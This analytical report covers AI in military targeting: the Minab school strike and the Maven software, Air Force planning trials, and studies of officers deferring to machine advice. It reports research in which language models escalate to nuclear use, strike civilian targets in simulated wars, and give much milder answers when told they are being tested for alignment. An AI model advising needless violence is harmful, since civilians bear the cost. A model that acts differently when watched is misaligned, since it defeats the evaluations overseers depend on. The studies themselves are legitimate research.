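Compulsory vetting would have caught the error only if it had required new evidence. Analysts who checked the entry against the same database would have found that the two matched, much as in earlier reviews. If a rule had required someone to look at a recent image, search public sources and write down the building's current use, they would very likely have found that it was a school. These steps would also take longer than ticking a box, so a commander in a hurry would be tempted to shorten them.

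A database link is the most convincing of the counterfactuals, because the correct information already existed. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the target's entry, a planner would have read specifically how the site had changed, which is much harder to ignore than a warning that the file is old. The link would not have helped with sites where no analyst had noticed a change.

Software could have done some of those checks. The Decoder mentions automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The human reviewers seem to have failed because checking thousands of entries is tedious, which doesn't affect a program. Israeli officers in Gaza used machines mainly to add names and buildings to a list, but in Minab a machine would have been useful for taking the school off one.

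### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir says the system can also find mistakes that human reviewers missed. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

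These changes are the best evidence in this case that machines can support judgement as well as hurry it. They leave the decision with a person and give that person a reason to say no. Central Command has published no test results, so how well the changes work is unknown. A fair test would run the new software on the target list as it stood on 27 February and count how many false entries it flags, including Minab, and how many valid ones. The second count matters because officers would soon learn to click past the warnings if too many were needless.

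The new version still cannot correct the official databases. If Maven detects that a naval building has become a school, someone has to change the entry by hand, and until then another command could take the old information from the same source. The software also cannot make a commander stop. If CNN's account is accurate, the old system already produced warnings that commanders bypassed, and better warnings would help only if they were also harder to ignore.

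The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre got rid of most of its employees and a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). An assistant might let a small office read more reports, but it is a poor replacement for a colleague who can telephone the operations room and object.

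### The unpublished investigation

Erfan reports that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week. The third, in which analysts go through all the imagery and other intelligence, had not started by early July because no one had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They linked it to events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

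A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a version of it in April. Central Command has held it since. The US official said the command needed to look further into failures that went back years. Meanwhile, it let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, though commanders still launching strikes could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes. By 6 April American forces had hit some 12,000 more targets. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule required them to pause after killing so many civilians.

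In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, the closest the military has come to publicly accepting responsibility.

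On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body co-chaired by a Democrat and a Republican, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval might not guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five listed witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not establish what had happened at Minab.

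On 4 March, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran said that the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran's retaliation, violated the UN Charter, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. That judgement was about starting the war and did not depend on who had hit the school. The mission then began investigating the strike itself (Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*). Erfan wrote in September that the UN considers the strike a likely war crime.

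An honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make it one. Whether the strike was a war crime may therefore depend less on the old data than on whether commanders knew how old the data were. Human Rights Watch argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, which is a breach of the laws of war even if no one meant harm.

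In October the Pentagon decided to withhold the report until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It seems that the report had still not been released by early December. The public still does not know who approved the target, whether anyone vetted it, or what Maven displayed about it. In June Amnesty International USA complained that there was no further information about any use of AI. It also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran. The Pentagon has not said how many other entries on the opening day's list were as old as the one for Minab.

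## Trials of machine planning in Air Force experiments and wargames

Central Command has published no test results for Maven, but the US Air Force has tried similar planning software in unclassified experiments and released some of the scores. The experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, have been held in Las Vegas since April 2025. Over the same period, researchers have put language models in command of countries in simulated wars and counted how often they attacked, threatened or backed down. Most of the evidence on restraint comes from these simulated wars, since the Air Force's scores cover speed and whether a plan would work.

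### How the Air Force ran the trials

Each DASH experiment lasts up to two weeks and covers one part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight. Software teams build tools for that part, and the Air Force compares the results with those of crews working without the tools.

In the first experiment, tools from five software teams helped crews decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for something on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that American and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then through a similar one with the new tools. Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force command-and-control wing. Because the crews used the new tools second,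 practice may explain some of the improvement, though hardly all of it.

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered the choice of a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one military team took part. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes how developers watched crews do the job by hand before building their tools. The final test compared unaided crews with crews using the software on speed, number of options and quality. Some of the software's options were unworkable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for cloudy weather, when its sensor could not see the target. (He has no connection with Anthropic's model of the same name.)

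DASH 3, held that September, required complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for instance, might need a route, refuelling, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defences. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British crews. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, one of the less familiar problems was protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

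In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a trial called MASH. Different companies wrote the tools for identifying things, matching weapons to them and drafting courses of action, and a program from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between the tools (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). The Air Force announced another DASH round in September. This time a member of the Space Force led the crew, and the designers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figures for speed or quality.

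| Trial | With software | Unaided crews | Quality of the options | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Baseline | Similar error rates | Henley |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 8 seconds for 10 options | 16 minutes for 3 options | Accuracy about equal | The War Zone; U.S. Department of War |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, crews 48% | Henley |
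| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in about an hour (one captain's estimate) | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | No figure reported | DefenseScoop |

The Pentagon reported that machines in DASH 2 produced 30 times more options than crews did, which does not fit General Claude's figures of 10 against 3. The larger number may refer to total output, since two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution to one problem would need about 25 minutes, longer than the crews took to plan by hand. Software therefore has to shorten the list before anyone reads it, which leads to Talbert's triage trap.

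### What the 97 per cent measures

The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare best with best or average with average, but Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the best crew's. Picking the best tool after the test inflates its score, but that can explain only a little of the gap here. If all seven tools had been no better than the crews and each had produced 20 options, the highest-scoring tool would on average have scored about 63 per cent. The best tool was therefore almost certainly better than the crews at this test.

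The test also suited software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and given them an hour. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missile performance, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with the winning tool had also reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its program could use them. The one-minute figure presumably excludes that work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

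But in war, tired staffs also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read. If half the plans that trained crews produce under stress would not work, an unaided headquarters is a poor safeguard against bad plans, and a tool that stores the range of every missile would help. Ohlund did not present the tools as a replacement for staffs. He said that none was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

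The testers simulated the weather by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield, so DASH 3 offers little evidence that developers had fixed the fault that sent an infrared weapon into cloud. The Air Force also scored the plans itself, and it wants the programme to continue. The scores may be right, but outsiders cannot check them because Henley does not say how many options the judges scored or what made one "viable".

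A plan could get a perfect viability score even if a wiser commander would have called off the attack, because a judge looking at fuel, timing and routes would have no reason to fail it. The strike on the school in Minab was probably viable in this sense, since the missile hit the building the planners had targeted. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, DASH 3 tested how well software predicts whether a plan will work, after people had supplied the aims in a written statement of the commander's intent.

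Simulation might measure the quality of plans more fully. The US Army is developing a program that would let commanders simulate courses of action during an operation, and *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports that early work shows the idea is feasible. But a simulated plan can only fail in ways that the simulation's designers have included. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. According to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Niewood hopes to come closer by building artificial commanders with their own personalities, and the service will use AI to play both sides.

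### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers were already worried about how such artificial commanders might behave. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the problem.

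The most detailed study of newer models is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

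At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

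GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In games without a time limit it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. With a deadline it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. If the effect is real, a staff officer who tells a model that time is running out may get more violent advice, even if the officer's own headquarters invented the deadline. A model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline would then be less restrained under one, when people have less time to check its advice.

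The setting made escalation attractive. The countries were invented, one side had to win, and in some scenarios leaders were told that the opportunity might not come again. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. The rules are a weaker explanation for the absence of concessions, because the models could make a symbolic concession on every turn. Kennedy made a concession of that kind when he gave up the American missiles in Turkey, which helped end the Cuban crisis.

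These habits could matter even if no government ever gives a model any part in a nuclear decision, because the Air Force wants AI to play the enemy in its wargames. Officers who train against an opponent that never backs down may come to expect that of real enemies, and stop looking for an offer that would end a crisis.

### How often models choose force when asked once

A much larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a named real country in 151 scenarios, and repeated every question five times. CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon, produced the benchmark. In the crisis scenarios, models had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force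 in under 2 per cent of its answers and to threaten it in between 8 and 22 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. Part of the difference between the studies comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. A low rate on a single question can therefore mean a high risk over a long crisis. The actual share of Payne's games with nuclear use was twice as high, probably because the models were facing an opponent who was also escalating.

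The answers in the larger test were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether another run would have given a different answer. Models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be a bias, since some countries threaten early nuclear use in their doctrine.

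*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers some of the newest models in any of these tests, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian victims, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. He repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Ratings fell for all 20 models, and the overall average dropped to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

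The added sentence also changed which factor influenced the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, as the models did not clearly give civilian deaths more weight. An armed force that tells a model its values are being tested could therefore buy a product that weighs a war differently in use. Chupilkin does not conclude that any model was being deceptive, and his question was very simple, describing each factor only as "low" or "high".

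### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose what to bomb during a war. In each of his 90 simulations, a single model ran six invented countries, which chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were air strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

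Gemini struck at least one civilian target in 17 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 67 per cent. On average, Llama made 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), and random selection would have directed about 42 of them at civilian targets. The models therefore chose such targets less often than chance would, Gemini much less often than Llama. None avoided them entirely, though, and a human officer who recommended bombing a refugee camp once in a few hundred decisions would be dismissed.

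The harm also grew as the wars went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths from striking each dual-use and civilian target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose on these targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He warns that these are rough values for comparing models, and that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged violence.

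Existing rules would have stopped some of these recommendations from being carried out without senior approval. Drinkall cites a reported American threshold from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, under which a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. All five of his civilian targets are above that threshold. The menu also labelled the hospital correctly, and the test measured whether a model would choose to hit a civilian building that it had correctly identified. At Minab the file itself was wrong, so a model that never chose a civilian target in these simulations could still have approved that strike.

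### Comparisons with human players

None of the tests by Payne, Jensen, Chupilkin or Drinkall included human players, so they cannot show that people would have done better. Drinkall mentions the scholar John Emery's suggestion that abstract, computer-assisted wargames make escalation more likely, up to nuclear use, because they hide its moral consequences. If Emery is right, some of the models' violent choices may be due to the kind of game they were playing.

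In the best direct comparison, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was worded. They also failed to take account of differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues put it more mildly, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Lamparth and colleagues reported that people and models agreed considerably at a general level but differed in particular actions. Nobody has published the same comparison with the models of late 2026.

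Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 give some evidence of how models work alongside people. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe how students on a staff course used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, to draft a plan for a war in the Pacific. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team took half an hour to notice, and even then one member deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

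In the other exercise, Army strategists drew up an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. This is the only case in these studies where people visibly softened a model's advice, but the evidence is weak. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call both exercises anecdotal. The students had time and an instructor, and nobody recorded what they would have proposed without the machine.

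Wilcox and Metcalf take Donovan's failure to consider Taiwan in the same exercise as proof that language models cannot reason about anything without precedent. However, the students did not consider Taiwan either, and neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. One exercise with GPT-4o, a model that was a year old at the time, cannot support a conclusion about what all such systems can do.

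No human comparison exists for models' treatment of civilians, and the limits reported from Gaza show that people are not always restrained either. A model's advice could be more or less restrained than the orders of the army using it, and the published tests do not show which is more likely.

### Speed, workable plans and restraint

Any reasonable correction to the results would still leave a gain in speed. As with Maven, the value of that gain depends on how the staff uses the time saved. A crew could take a machine's plan from DASH 3 after one minute, spend 18 minutes checking it for faults, and finish no later than a crew that drafted its own. The trials timed the drafting, but the published results do not include how long anyone spent checking the plans.

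The evidence on tactical quality supports only the claim that the best tool made more workable plans than stressed crews did when the problem was well described and the data were clean. In the first two rounds, the machines' error rate or accuracy was only about equal to people's. A good score on one step also does not guarantee a good plan. If software did all 13 steps with 97 per cent reliability on each, and nobody caught the mistakes, about a third of the finished plans would contain at least one.

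In these tests, the models' restraint varied with the product, the deadline, the country and a single sentence in the prompt. An armed force therefore has reason to test the exact system it means to use, under time pressure and without disclosing the purpose of the test. The results do not prove that the system would be less restrained than the staff it advises.

The Air Force could measure all three in one experiment. The experiment would need to include a few targets that are easy to strike but that a careful officer would refuse, such as a naval building whose file was written before a playground was built next to it, and count how often crews held back with and without the software. The September 2026 round came close, because its designers changed the rules of engagement halfway through. They could have recorded whether the tools stopped proposing attacks that the new rules forbade,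 but the Air Force has not published a result.

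## Whether officers keep their judgement when machines advise them

An officer who spends years approving a machine's proposals may get worse at deciding without it. The American philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* that soldiers who hand moral decisions about force to machines could lose the ability to make those decisions well. She called this "moral deskilling", borrowing a word that sociologists had used since the 1970s for the effect of automatic machine tools on skilled machinists.

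### Vallor's argument

Vallor's first premise comes from Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts, by practising. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first copying someone honest, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how much. Vallor calls this practical knowledge moral skill. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but even someone with good intentions will go wrong without it.

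Her second premise is that automation removes the decisions on which soldiers practise. She assumes for the sake of argument that the machines decide better than people do, without anger, fear or laziness, so proof that targeting software is accurate would not refute her. One of her examples was already close to real. In 2012 researchers at West Point published an algorithm that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Vallor asked what moral skills officers would still be using if they relied on one program to choose the person and on others to choose between killing and capture.

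The third premise is that supervising a machine does not replace the lost practice. A supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to object, or may be watching dozens of machines at once. Vallor also argues that people can judge when to overrule a decision only if they have made many such decisions themselves and learned from their mistakes. The damage might take a generation to appear, because the first officers to supervise a new system would have learned the job before the system arrived.

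Vallor concludes that there would be harm even if civilian deaths did not rise, because somebody in the chain of command has to apply the rules of engagement in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. She also thinks that ideals such as honour and compassion help a society to distinguish its soldiers from hired killers and to welcome them home. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more certain than Vallor that soldiers' virtues will decline. He expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slacken until these virtues exist in little more than name.

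Kahneman and Klein's findings about expertise fit the third premise but cast some doubt on the first, because an officer who approves a strike seldom gets the prompt and clear feedback that makes practice useful. Someone who approves hundreds of strikes without hearing what happened to the people inside the buildings may become more practised at giving approval without improving their judgement.

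### Hovd's reply and other objections

In *Tools of war and virtue*, the Norwegian philosopher Sigurd Hovd (2023) says he thinks Vallor misidentifies the danger. He objects that her argument works only if moral judgement in war is a special kind that people can learn only in war. In a later paper that he quotes, Vallor writes that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues in a classroom "or even in a simulator". Most soldiers see little combat, so on that view hardly any of them could have had the skill that machines are supposed to take away. Civilian control of the armed forces would also make little sense, because few members of Congress have fought in a war.

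Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson realised what was happening and landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a strict Georgia family that condemned racism, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. He suggests that a man like that could probably have supervised machines well too. But Thompson is famous because he was exceptional, and many of the men who shot the villagers had presumably also been to church. His case shows that moral judgement can come from outside war, but not that an ordinary upbringing is enough to produce it.

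In Hovd's account, a skill depends on its surroundings. American professional basketball widened the lane in front of the basket in 1951 and again in 1964 to curb its tallest players. Those players kept their abilities, but some of what they could do no longer won games. An officer's judgement similarly depends on the armed force's roles, rules and tools. Hovd sees little harm in moving moral knowledge from officers' heads into procedures or software, as long as the institution still has it. He fears deskilling in which the institution loses its capacity to act well.

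The strike on the school in Minab fits Hovd's account better than Vallor's. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 had the skill, and the institution failed to use it. Still, Hovd may be too relaxed about moving knowledge into software. If no officer can recognise a case the rules have missed, nobody will know the rules need changing. An institution therefore probably has to keep some people with the skill to keep the knowledge.

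*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, doubts that "deskilling" is a suitable concept for the problem. It also argues that writers confuse the warrior with the soldier and rely on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. The criticism about speculation was fairer when Vallor was writing about future robots. Officers have since described hasty approvals in Gaza, though they were using a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The criticism about warriors still has some force, because an intelligence officer at a screen needs courage under fire less than patience and a willingness to displease superiors.

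Vallor does not think the decline is inevitable. She calls it an empirical question, and observes that computers have moved many office workers from filing and copying to harder work. Armies can also dull officers' judgement without computers, by giving them templates and decision trees. She would restrict automation to tasks that people consistently do very badly. Elsewhere, she suggests, software could improve moral skill by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield, or by showing soldiers how their pattern of decisions compares with standards of restraint. Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab, which help analysts see whether a building is civilian, resemble the first suggestion.

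Her empirical question covers both whether officers defer to a machine while they still have the skill to disagree with it and whether they lose that skill over months and years. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on deference but very few on loss of skill.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds. In most of these, after the person answered, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. The researchers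 described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

The main results come from AI advice in the five easier rounds, when people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
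| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often automation bias occurred. They appear to be shares of all the trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have led anyone to a wrong answer. (With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 such trials, close to the 516 in the table.) When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, their estimates were about twice as high, though cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

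The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have come with correct advice, so the 229 recorded rejections imply that cadets turned down good advice 89 per cent of the time, which is difficult to believe. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the 229 probably include many trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

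If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, the AI would have correctly contradicted them about 59 times, and they accepted its advice in 29 of those cases. On this rough estimate, they rejected good advice about half the time when it could have helped them, and more often if time pressure made their first answers worse. Algorithm aversion may well have been common, but we cannot tell from the published counts how common it was.

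Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains why cadets resisted wrong advice better, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would produce, and people who don't know the answer have more reason to take advice. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only crudely. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the same analysis, people's knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to whether they followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that lessons about AI were responsible.

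The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer with the same habit would depend heavily on whoever certified the system.

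Cadets in an introductory course are also a long way from command. They were in no danger, and no superior was demanding more targets. The design could measure only the kind of automation bias in which people act on wrong advice, not the kind in which they fail to act because the machine raises no alarm, as some of the staff responsible for Minab seem to have done.

### Why some people follow random advice and others ignore it

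Other experiments have produced much more deference, or none. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone mission. In each round, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

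The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time, and it had told them that it could be wrong. Even so, they changed their answers in 58 per cent of those cases in a university sample of 135 and in 67 per cent in an online sample of 423. In the university sample, people's initial answers were right 72 per cent of the time, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent in those rounds. A machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

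At the other extreme, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that labels like those from object-recognition software had no detectable influence on decisions to shoot. In the study, 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In each film, a stranger carrying a rifle, a camera or a telephone approached the cadets' comrades, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. A study of 81 people could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as Holbrook and colleagues found.

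The difference probably comes more from the evidence people had than from their military training. The Australians could watch the stranger for about 20 seconds, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and those who deferred had been less confident from the start. Even the civilians in the West Point comparison, who had no military training, followed wrong advice much less often than the people in the drone simulation, though the two studies count it differently. So people seem to defer mainly when they have little other evidence. An officer with a name, a score and a recording of a man's voice is in a situation much closer to the drone simulation than to the gunsight experiment.

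### Soldiers who say they distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes the largest military study of this question, two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the paper's main finding as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (reluctance to rely on algorithms), especially when a strike might do a lot of collateral damage.

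This is hard to reconcile with officers in Gaza who approved names in seconds. The difference may be partly because people behave more carefully when researchers are watching. The experiment also asked individuals for their own decisions, whereas in Gaza the army had told officers that they could adopt Lavender's results without examining the evidence. A soldier can distrust a program and still follow an order to use it. A reader of the paper commented under Schneier's post that participants who felt more vengeful approved more strikes. If that is right, officers' attitudes to the enemy may have mattered in Gaza as well as their attitudes to the software.

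When the Israeli system's recommendations came with explanations, aversion fell and participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. But lower aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Suppose a program's explanation for nominating a man is that he keeps changing his phone. An officer who knows that displaced families swap phones can use that explanation to reject the nomination, while one who doesn't may find it convincing.

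More senior American officers have also expressed reservations. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey described imaginary AI systems and varied their features at random to find which features changed the officers' answers. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members also questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI in a war against a comparable power.

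These war-college students are much closer to real command than cadets are, but Lushenko measured the trust they reported. The army targeter Manson described also distrusted Maven at first, and a 12-minute experiment like the one at West Point cannot show whether such distrust survives months of use.

Scepticism about individual recommendations also does little to limit the number of strikes. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats that number as a separate effect of such software.

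### Advice on a moral question

Identifying an aircraft takes prediction more than judgement. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Vallor's subject. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose among five options for who would die in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians would kill about six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million.

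The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and 30 of the 62 moved towards that option, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. When it next recommended keeping civilian deaths low instead, 28 of those 30 moved again. About a third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had in their first choice, while only one ended up protecting them less. The robot and human assistants were about equally persuasive, although some cadets advised by the robot wrote comments such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

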